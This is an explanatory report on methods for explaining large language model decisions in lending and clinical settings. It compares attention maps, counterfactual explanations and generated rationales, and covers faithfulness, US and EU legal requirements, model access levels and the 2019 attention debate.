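# Explaining large language model outputs in finance and healthcare: attention visualisation, counterfactual explanations and generated rationales compared

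## What counts as an explanation of a language model's output

A large language model is a neural network that takes some words and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Banks and hospitals also use them for narrower jobs, such as sorting loan applications or suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's notes. In these settings someone usually wants to know why the model gave its answer, perhaps the applicant, the doctor who has to act on the suggestion, or an auditor. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, define an explanation as an answer to such a "why" question, which people reach by taking evidence from the model and interpreting it. This definition admits answers of very different quality, and judging them requires a rough idea of how a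 language model produces its output.

### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, go through the steps. Software splits the prompt (the text that the user or the bank sends) into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers of the network, whose internal settings training has already fixed. Out of the last layer comes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

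p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. In the textbook's example, the network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is added, it assigns "the" a probability of 0.77 as the next token.

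Software can choose each token by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), so nothing it writes after its answer can have influenced that answer.

### Getting a decision out of it

A model that has only learned to continue web text is poor at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model was told to translate "The small dog" into French and instead produced an English sentence about the dog crossing the road. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on a large set of instructions paired with suitable responses. Some of these pairs are classification tasks, such as an instruction to label the sentiment of a sentence, followed by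 the response "Negative". This training lets a bank get a decision from the model by asking for one.

One simple prompt in *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tells the model that it is an expert in financial analysis and asks for "Y" if the person is likely to repay the loan and "N" if not. The applicant's details and the word "Answer:" follow, and the decision is whichever letter the software picks next. In an older method, developers add an output layer to the network and train it on labelled examples to return a score for each class. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, associate this method with models of up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A classifier like this can't give its reasons in words because it outputs only scores.

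In an invented loan application, the applicant has an income of 38,000 a year, spends 46% of it on debt payments, and has two missed payments on record. In a free-text note, the applicant mentions a recent change of job. Prompted to answer "approve" or "decline", the model answers "decline".

The model can output that one word even when the two options score fairly close together. Suppose the raw scores (invented too) were 2.0 for "decline" and 1.2 for "approve", with every other token far behind. Softmax turns them into about 69% and 31%. With greedy decoding, the bank sees only "decline". With sampling, the same application would get "approve" in roughly three runs out of ten. Someone who asks why the model declined would probably want to know that before hearing about debt payments.

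Language models generate clinical suggestions in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin give an exam question about a 32-year-old man with a painful shoulder, with four muscles to choose from, labelled A to D, so the answer is again a single token. But a free-text suggestion runs over many tokens, each with its own probabilities, so anyone who wants an explanation has to decide which part of the sentence to explain, such as the choice of drug or the dose.

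### Three common kinds of answer

An attention map shows a model's attention weights, usually as shading over the words of the input. Each weight measures how much one position in the text draws on another inside the network, as a share of the total. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the model would have approved the same applicant if their debt payments had been lower. A generated rationale is the model's own written explanation of its output, such as "the debt burden is high and the applicant has missed payments".

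Attention visualisation, counterfactual explanations and generated rationales all concern a single output. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call such explanations local and distinguish them from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a whole model works, down to the groups of components that handle a particular task.

A rationale can only have influenced a decision if the model wrote the rationale first, though one written afterwards may still happen to describe the cause correctly. Researchers call a rationale that comes first a chain of thought when the model writes it step by step. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) required the decision first and a one-sentence reason after it. For most of its experiments it also switched off "thinking", the working-out that many current models write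 before they answer. The template in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) puts the message to the loan officer first and the decision at the end. A loan officer who sees only the finished text, which the bank's software may have rearranged, cannot tell which the model wrote first.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can judge an explanation by how accurately it represents what actually led the model to its output, or by how convincing they find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called the first faithfulness and the second plausibility, and argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous.

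An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the job change decided the outcome in the invented application, so that deleting only the note about it changes the model's answer to "approve". A rationale about debt payments and missed payments would still satisfy almost any loan officer, but it would be unfaithful because it omits the job change. "Declined because the applicant recently changed jobs" would be much more faithful, but the officer would probably conclude that something was wrong with the system.

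*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an actual model's decisions on two versions of a loan application. The applicant is a 52-year-old dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, who wants to borrow $3,064 for legal expenses. The model approved the version in flawless English, with reasoning about her low debts and stable profession. It rejected the version with the same financial details and frequent grammatical errors, on the ground that her credit score was "too low to approve". The quoted reasoning doesn't mention grammar. One pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model that samples its tokens may give different answers to identical text, so a claim of bias needs many such pairs. But each rationale looks like ordinary credit reasoning when read alone, so even a careful reading of the rejection would not have revealed the inconsistency.

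This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People can't see how the model arrived at its output, so they judge whether the explanation is plausible. Testing whether explanations help users do better work doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and score better, even though every explanation misrepresented what the model had done.

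They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation of it. A wrong answer with a faithful explanation is less alarming. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such an explanation is quite useful to whoever has to catch the error. For example, a doctor can reject a suggestion after learning that it relied on an out-of-date lab value.

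Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's computation, so there will be inputs on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg think that searching for such counterexamples is unproductive. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task, or for inputs similar to the one being explained, but they leave open how to measure "enough".

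### What people mean by "the real reasoning"

People who ask what actually led a model to its output treat at least three questions as one, and an answer to one of them can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

A person asking for an explanation may want to know which inputs the output depends on. An outsider can test this by changing the application and checking whether the answer changes. If removing the job note consistently changes "decline" to "approve", over enough runs to rule out chance, then the output depends on the note.

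People asking for an explanation may instead want to know what computation the model performed, which is harder to find out. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a program that labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. A program could produce these labels just by checking for words such as "great", without understanding the sentences. A simple word list would mislabel "The movie was not great", but a longer list could get that right too. Written steps also fail to show which computation took place. In an example from Atakishiyev and colleagues, a model works out that someone who has 10 apples, eats 3 and collects 5 ends up with 12. The answer is right, but the text would be the same whether the model did the arithmetic or matched a pattern from its training data.

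Finally, they may want to know whether the decision was justified. This is a question about the world and the lender's rules, so looking inside the model doesn't settle it. Whether 46% is too much debt depends on how borrowers in that position have repaid and how much risk the bank wants to take. Rizzo and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining a model and explaining the data it works on.

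The answers can differ in a single case. If the bank's policy caps debt payments at 40% of income, declining the invented applicant is correct. But the model may have declined the application because of the job note, and it might approve the next applicant with the same debts and a steadier career. A rationale that cites the cap would then justify the decision but misstate why the model made it. The bank could use that rationale to defend the decision to a regulator, but not to predict how the model will treat later applicants.

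Counterfactual explanations address how the output depends on the input. An attention map shows a small part of the computation, which still has to be interpreted. In the terms of Rizzo and colleagues, the attention weights are evidence, and "the model relied on this word" is an interpretation that may be wrong even when the weights are exactly right. Generated rationales are the most confusing of the three because they tend to offer a justification for the output worded as an account of what caused it.

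Researchers who test faithfulness mostly do so from the outside, so they need some bridge from inputs and outputs to the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
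- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

Mueller's word list already counts against the idea that equal predictions mean equal reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the assumptions holds for large language models. The same model can give different outputs to the same prompt. Deleting a comma can change an answer, so similar inputs can't safely be assumed to get similar treatment. A model may also keep answering from what it learned in training after the tester has removed the words that were supposed to matter. The assumption that inputs contribute independently looks doubtful in lending anyway, since debt payments of 46% of income leave far less to live on at an income of 38,000 than at 380,000. Tests that change the input are still good evidence about what the output depends on, but they are rather indirect evidence about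 the computation.

### Explaining a model or narrating another one

A bank may use a language model only to write the decision letter. A conventional scoring model takes the numbers and returns "decline", and a separate tool calculates how much each feature contributed. The tool may report these contributions as SHAP values, for example, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The language model then writes the letter from these figures, a use that Zhao and colleagues listed in 2023. The letter can read exactly like a generated rationale, but it describes a decision made by the scoring model.

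A letter that narrates a scoring model's figures can be wrong because the figures misrepresent the model or because the letter misrepresents the figures. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models over-interpret such figures, omit some of them or make up causal claims, and they recommend tight prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step. A clerk can check the letter against the figures, but a model's account of its own decision comes with no figures to check it against. If the language model is given only the application and the verdict, the clerk can't make this check either, and the letter is a guess at the reasons a sensible lender might have had.

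Some cases are mixed. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts how loans will turn out, and one version of the prompt includes a machine-learning model's prediction for the same loan. Including it improved the language model's results. The paper uses a statistical test to check whether the language model merely repeats that prediction, in which case its forecast would add nothing for someone who already had the other model's. If the language model does more than repeat it, an explanation has to cover both where the machine-learning prediction came from and what the language model did with it. The invented application is simpler because it involves no scoring model, and "decline" is the language model's own output.

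## Settling who needs the explanation, what the law requires and what access allows

Suppose the rejected applicant, the loan officer and a government bank examiner all ask about the invented "decline". Each will use the answer differently, so one explanation probably won't serve them all. The law entitles some of them to particular information, and the company supplying the model may not give the bank enough access to work that information out.

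### Who is asking

A rejected applicant may want to correct a mistake, contest the decision or apply again later. To correct a mistake, the applicant only needs to know which facts the model received. To contest the decision, the applicant also needs to know which of those facts affected it, because there is little point in disputing a missed payment that made no difference. To reapply, the applicant needs to know how much would have to change. A patient usually deals with a clinician rather than directly with the model. The patient mostly needs to know the medical reasons for the treatment, and that software suggested it, to ask sensible questions before agreeing.

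A loan officer has to decide whether to follow or overrule the model, and then defend that choice. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. Drawing on earlier studies, they describe the typical user as numerate but not an AI specialist, and as needing an explanation good enough for a file note or a reply to a regulator. Their interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable, and ease of understanding shaped whether they trusted and used a tool. Trusting a tool because its explanations are easy to understand is risky, since a false rationale can still be good enough for a file note.

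Clinicians have less time. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose that clinicians rate an explanation for relevance, for coherence with medical knowledge and for whether they can act on it. They give length of stay as an example of a factor that clinicians can't act on. Patients who have been in hospital for a long time are more likely to deteriorate, but a doctor can't change how long they have already been there. Brankovic and colleagues would keep such factors off the main display, or show them only as optional context. This suits a busy ward, but it makes the explanation somewhat less faithful to the model. If length of stay produced most of a high risk score, a doctor who sees only the vital signs may look for a problem that isn't there. Brankovic and colleagues also warn that counterfactual explanations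 may be impractical in intensive care, where staff have no time for "what if" questions.

A model validator, who tests a bank's model before and during its use, is less concerned with any single applicant than with predicting how the model will treat future applications. For the validator, an explanation of one refusal is at best a hypothesis to test on other cases. Two years later, a regulator may compare what the bank told the applicant with what the model did. This requires a record of the exact prompt, the model version, the output and how the bank produced its explanation. Even a well-written explanation is of little use to the validator or the regulator if they can't rerun the case.

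### Credit decisions in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal is one kind of "adverse action", and the written notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

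The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to what researchers mean by faithfulness. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as the age of a car. If the note about the job change led the model to decline the invented application, the notice has to mention it. A notice that listed only debt payments and missed payments would break the rule, even if it looked sensible.

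The rule is much less strict about whether applicants can understand the reasons. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. So a lender can comply with a notice that gives the applicant very little idea of what to do next.

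It is less clear how a lender should pick the principal reasons when a language model made the decision. For a conventional scoring system, the commentary describes a method that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. If an applicant scores 12 points for debt burden against an average of 30, and 20 for payment history against an average of 25, the shortfalls are 18 and 5, so debt burden comes first. A language model that answers "decline" assigns no points. The commentary permits other methods that produce substantially similar results, but that comparison means little without points.

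A separate rule for "judgmental" systems requires the reasons to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but a language model isn't a person. Lenders that combine the two kinds of system must take the reasons from whichever part the applicant failed. If a scorecard passes an applicant and a language model then rejects them over a free-text note, the reasons presumably have to come from the language model's review. A lender could estimate those reasons with attribution scores, which quantify how much each part of the input contributed. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* that such scores can inform the review of an adverse action notice but don't by themselves make it legally sufficient.

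The CFPB once gave more direct guidance on algorithms. Its Circular 2022-03 dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI could not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if none of them accurately described the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, though the bureau said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

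Withdrawing the circulars didn't change Regulation B, which they only interpreted. The bureau amended the regulation itself in 2026, effective July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the main changes remove liability for policies that are neutral as written but disadvantage a protected group more than others, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programs. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, with no exception for models that are hard to explain.

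### Credit decisions in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disagreed about how much a company had to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

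A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it gave her showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling the case pointed out that the right to information would be worthless if a company could give false information and nobody could check it.

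The expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right with a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. EU law therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible, and its standard for intelligibility goes well beyond Regulation B.

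The court also suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The invented applicant, for example, might be told that the model would have approved the loan with debt payments at 35% of income. But the court didn't make this kind of explanation compulsory. A single counterfactual may also fall short of the judgment's requirement that applicants be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, because the statement about 35% could be true and still leave out the job note.

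Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Having a loan officer approve every decision may not exempt a bank from Article 15(1)(h) if the officer does little more than sign. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

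The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a right that doesn't depend on full automation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are covered. Article 86 requires explanations to be intelligible. It requires them to be faithful at most by implication, since a false account of the system's role could hardly count as meaningful. A bank might still comply without explaining how the model weighed its inputs. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

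The date from which people can use Article 86 has become uncertain. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

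Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those requirements, so postponing them doesn't obviously postpone the right to an explanation. But the right only covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the requirements, so a lender could argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until December 2027. Building a compliance plan on that argument would be risky without checking the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the changes marked. The GDPR right applies in the meantime anyway.

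### Clinical suggestions

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as one. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, on several conditions. One is that the software must let the health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on it. If software doesn't meet the conditions, its maker may have to go through the FDA's device process.

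The FDA explains the condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, logic and supporting data. It also wants clinicians to know what information is missing about the particular patient. Urgent decisions fit the exemption badly because a doctor who must act within minutes has little time to review this material.

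The condition mainly requires the explanation to be intelligible. Suppose a language model suggests lowering the dose of a drug and cites the patient's kidney function and a published guideline. The doctor can check both and decide whether the suggestion is sound without knowing how the model works. In that sense, a good justification is enough, even if the model arrived at the suggestion some other way.

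That reading is a little too simple, though, because the clinician is supposed to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and a sound justification may not be its basis, as with the debt cap in the loan example. If "basis" has its ordinary meaning, the condition probably requires some faithfulness, but the FDA's recommendations focus on what the clinician can read and check. Whether doctors who get such explanations make better decisions is a separate question.

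European patients can't rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act for an explanation when a diagnostic tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such tools aren't on the article's list of covered uses. The GDPR right is also hard to use when a doctor really does make the decision.

### Model risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors also care about explanations, because a bank that misunderstands its models can lose a lot of money. The main US guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from 2011, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. Many articles on explainable AI in finance still cite SR 11-7.

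The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to decide on suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a conventional scoring model but not a language model that writes "approve" or "decline". When a scoring model makes the decision and a language model writes the letter, the guidance applies only to the score. A smaller language model with an added classification layer is arguably still covered, because it generates no text.

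For the models it covers, the guidance comes closest to recommending that banks keep a record. Banks should document their models and test whether the design is sound, and the agencies mention "interpretability measures" as one practical way to do that when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. The guidance does not entitle applicants to an explanation. More specific rules for language models may follow, since the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*.

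The agencies also acknowledge that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methodology, but they still expect the bank to validate the product. Many banks and hospitals that use language models owe someone an explanation, while another company has the numbers that would help them produce it. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* that today's methods can't meet the financial rules for language models at all.

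### What each level of access allows

With black-box access, an outsider can study a model only by sending it text and reading the replies. Some commercial providers also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. People who run a model on their own machines have its full weights (parameters) and can inspect anything it computes.

| Access | What the user can compute | What the user can't compute |
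|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | How often each answer comes up over repeated runs; the effect of removing part of the input (occlusion); whether a counterfactual is valid; whether a generated rationale fits the model's behaviour when the input changes; rough SHAP values, at the cost of many runs | Attention maps; gradients; the exact probability of an answer |
| Token probabilities | All of the above, often with far fewer runs; how close the decision was; effects too small to change the answer | Attention maps; gradients |
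| Full weights | All of the above; attention maps; gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input's numbers; experiments that alter values inside the network during a run | Any of this in words, without someone to interpret the numbers |

Token probabilities matter more than one might expect. The invented model gave "decline" a probability of 69%. Suppose that deleting the missed payments lowers this to 60%. With greedy decoding, a bank with black-box access sees "decline" both times and may conclude that the missed payments made no difference. With sampling, it can estimate the two probabilities by running each version n times and counting. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

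SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.69 and p₂ = 0.60, a bank that can't read the probabilities needs about 225 runs of each version before the nine-point difference is twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. A bank that can read them needs one run of each. Testing 20 parts of the application this way takes 21 runs with access to the probabilities and several thousand without it.

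This advantage mostly disappears when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Its reasoning usually points to one answer by the end, so the probability of "decline" may be close to 100% even if the case was finely balanced at the start. Most of the uncertainty is then in which line of reasoning the model happened to write, and the bank has to go back to repeated runs to measure it.

### Why attention maps are usually unavailable

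A commercial model's attention weights exist only briefly, on the provider's computers, while the model computes the next token. The provider then returns the token without them. Providers have a commercial reason to keep such details private, since these could help a competitor work out how the model is built.

The amount of data is also a problem. A model computes attention separately in many components called heads, and in each head every token has a weight for itself and for every token before it. An application of 1,000 tokens therefore has 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 weights per head. A moderately sized model might have 32 layers with 32 heads each, which would produce about 512 million weights for one application. To save memory and time, much of the software that runs language models works through these weights in small blocks and discards each block after use, so it never stores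 the full set. Even someone with full access to the model may therefore need to switch to slower software to get an attention map.

In practice, a bank that wants attention maps has to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. It can't use that model's attention maps to explain a commercial model's decision, because the two models may have relied on different parts of the application even if both declined it.

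### Why displayed reasoning differs from the full text

Commercial providers often show users only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to write such reasoning. It hid the full text and displayed a model-written summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

A summary may leave out the part of the reasoning that mattered. Suppose the model writes 900 words about the invented application, mostly on debt payments, and in one sentence calls the job change decisive. A 60-word summary could easily mention only the debt. The full text might also be an unfaithful account of the computation, which would leave the summary's reader two steps removed from what the model did. When the reasoning is hidden, the bank also can't run some useful tests, such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake to see whether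 the answer changes. It can still delete the job note and run the application again, and in a case like this it would probably learn more from that than from the summary.

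## Drawing and reading an attention map

Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers and saves the attention weights while the model processes the invented application. An analyst can then shade each word by its weight and put the picture in the applicant's file. How much we can learn from the picture about the refusal depends on what the model does with the weights afterwards.

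### How a model computes attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network in which attention updates each token's vector (its list of numbers) at every layer, using the vectors of other tokens. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

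The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get vectors called the query, the key and the value. Q, K and V are tables with one query, key or value per row. The ᵀ swaps K's rows and columns so that the multiplication pairs every query with every key, giving one score per pair of tokens. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, compensates for this. Softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, and multiplying these by V gives each position a weighted sum of the value vectors.

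Queries and keys determine the attention weights, which set how much one position draws on another. An attention map shows only these weights, not the values, which determine what the position receives.

In an invented example with a single head, the model is about to answer, and its last position draws on three tokens, which are the start-of-text marker (which the software puts in front of every prompt), "missed" and "salary". Their scaled scores (the entries of QKᵀ/√d) are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. We also assume that the rest of the model converts each value vector into a push towards "decline" of the size shown.

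| Token | Scaled score | Attention weight | Push of its value | Contribution (weight × push) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "missed" | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| "salary" | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

"Missed" contributes almost nine tenths of the total push of 0.56, but someone reading the map would think that the model relied mainly on the start marker.

The map also doesn't show in which direction each word pushed. If the value for "salary" had been −5, the word would have contributed −0.45 and nearly cancelled out the missed payments, but it would still have had the palest shade of the three.

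### Choosing which weights to show

A layer has several heads, each with its own matrices. The model joins their outputs and passes the result through another matrix, then through a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,024 grids of attention weights for one application. The analyst has to reduce these grids to one shade per word, and each choice about how to do this can change the map.

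To see what the model attended to when it produced "decline", the analyst needs the row of the grid for the last token of the prompt, perhaps the colon after "Answer", not the row for "decline" itself. If the model reasoned in writing before answering, the correct row may put most of its weight on that reasoning and very little on the application.

In BERT, an older classifier, any position can draw on the whole text, including what comes after it (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability in Practice*). A map of a BERT classifier usually shows the row for a special token, whose final vector the classifier uses to make its decision.

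Drawing a single map also means combining the weights from several attention heads. The two usual methods, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), are to take each token's average weight across the heads or its highest weight. Suppose that four heads give "missed" weights of 0.60, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and that all four give "income" 0.30. Averaging puts "income" first, with 0.30 against 0.18, while taking the maximum puts "missed" first, with 0.60 against 0.30. Neither map is wrong, and the weights themselves give no reason to prefer one.

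Eggen and colleagues cite earlier findings that the early layers of one language model attended mostly according to position, while deeper layers picked up relationships over longer distances. A map of an early layer may therefore show little more than which words are next to each other.

Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying the weights along each path from the input to the answer and adding up the paths. Suppose the answer position gives "payments" a weight of 0.5 in layer two, and "payments" gives "missed" a weight of 0.8 in layer one. The path through "payments" then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to the score for "missed". The model also carries each position's old vector forward alongside the attention output, so rollout usually treats half of each new vector as coming from the old one. That halves both weights and cuts the path's contribution to 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The half is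 a convention, and the real proportion varies between positions and layers.

A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the answer. Lopardo and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues both report that other researchers have proved that attention flows are Shapley values, the quantities on which SHAP values are based. The proof offers limited reassurance, because the total that these Shapley values divide up is the flow through the pipes rather than the model's score for "decline". Rollout and flow both ignore the value vectors, so neither would correct the mistake about the start marker.

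Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector takes the values into account. This would lower the ranking of a start marker whose value vector is short, but a long vector may still point in a direction unrelated to the decision.

Gradient weighting addresses this more directly. For each attention weight, the software calculates how much the score for "decline" would change if that weight rose slightly, then multiplies the result by the weight. In the three-token example, the gradients are the pushes, so the products equal the contributions in the table. In a deep network, the products only approximate the contributions. The version that Eggen and colleagues use also sets negative gradients to zero. It would therefore hide everything that counted in the applicant's favour, which is a serious omission in a close case.

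### Why the most attended word may matter little

Another reason, besides the value vectors, is that attention tends to collect on uninformative tokens. Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when none of the available tokens is useful to it, and in many language models much of the weight then falls on the start marker or punctuation.

The start marker still affects the output quite a lot, because it holds down the weight on the other tokens. If the software blocked it in the example, softmax would divide its share between the other two tokens, raising the weight on "missed" to 0.73 and the total push towards "decline" from 0.56 to 1.46. But every application starts with the same marker, so it can't explain why the model declined this one.

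Information also gets mixed as it passes through the layers. After the first layer, the vector at "payments" contains some information from "missed". Many layers later, the vector at a full stop might contain a rough summary of the whole sentence. The map still shades the full stop, because that was the original token at that position.

Finally, some of the computation bypasses attention. Residual connections carry the old vectors forward, and feed-forward networks transform each vector on its own. In a standard transformer, information can move from one position to another only through attention, so the application can't affect the answer any other way. But the weights don't show what happens to the information once it arrives. A feed-forward network might turn "two missed payments" into a strong push towards "decline", or discard it.

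### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention maps explain anything, and people on both sides still cite the papers from that debate. The first two papers below tested recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and update a memory of what came before. These networks had a single layer of attention, just before the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such networks on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give different predictions.

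Jain and Wallace tested whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews, τ was about 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. When the task was to distinguish posts about hockey from posts about baseball, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. It rose to about 0.65 on both tasks in a simpler network that processed each word separately, with no running memory. On nearly every dataset, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings were also closer to each other than either was to the attention ranking. Jain and Wallace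 suspected that the running memory caused the low agreement, since it lets every word influence the vector at every position.

For "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, keeping everything else fixed. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the network's score was 0.01 with either. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

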